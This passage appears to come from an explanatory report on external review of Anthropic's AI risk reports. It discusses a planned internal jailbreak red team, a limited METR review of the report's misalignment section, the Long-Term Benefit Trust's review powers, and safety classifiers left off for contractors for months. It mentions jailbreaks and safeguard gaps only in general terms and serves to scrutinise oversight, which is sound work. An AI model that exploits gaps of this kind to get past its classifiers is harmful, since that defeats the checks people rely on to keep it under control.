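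One planned safeguard Mowshowitz lists is an internal red team that is better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in Anthropic's bounties combined. That standard may be too low. He observes that the UK institute seems much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other sources, so an internal team could beat the bounty participants and still miss jailbreaks that the best outsiders would find.

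Outside review so far has been limited. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, covers only one section of the August document, not the one on biological weapons. The reviewers call their work relatively lightweight and based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the document. Anthropic had the right to veto publication but did not use it, and it redacted nothing. The reviewers did not change their conclusions, but they expect different terms in future. Since April 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's board, request an external review of a risk report, but the trust did not request one for the August document.

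Self-assessments can be incomplete as well as biased. When Anthropic rated the risk "very low" in February, its classifiers had been off for contractors for about nine months, and the rating evidently did not take this into account. A reviewer who worked only from the company's document would also have missed the gap, but one with a contractor's login could have found it by sending a single forbidden test question.
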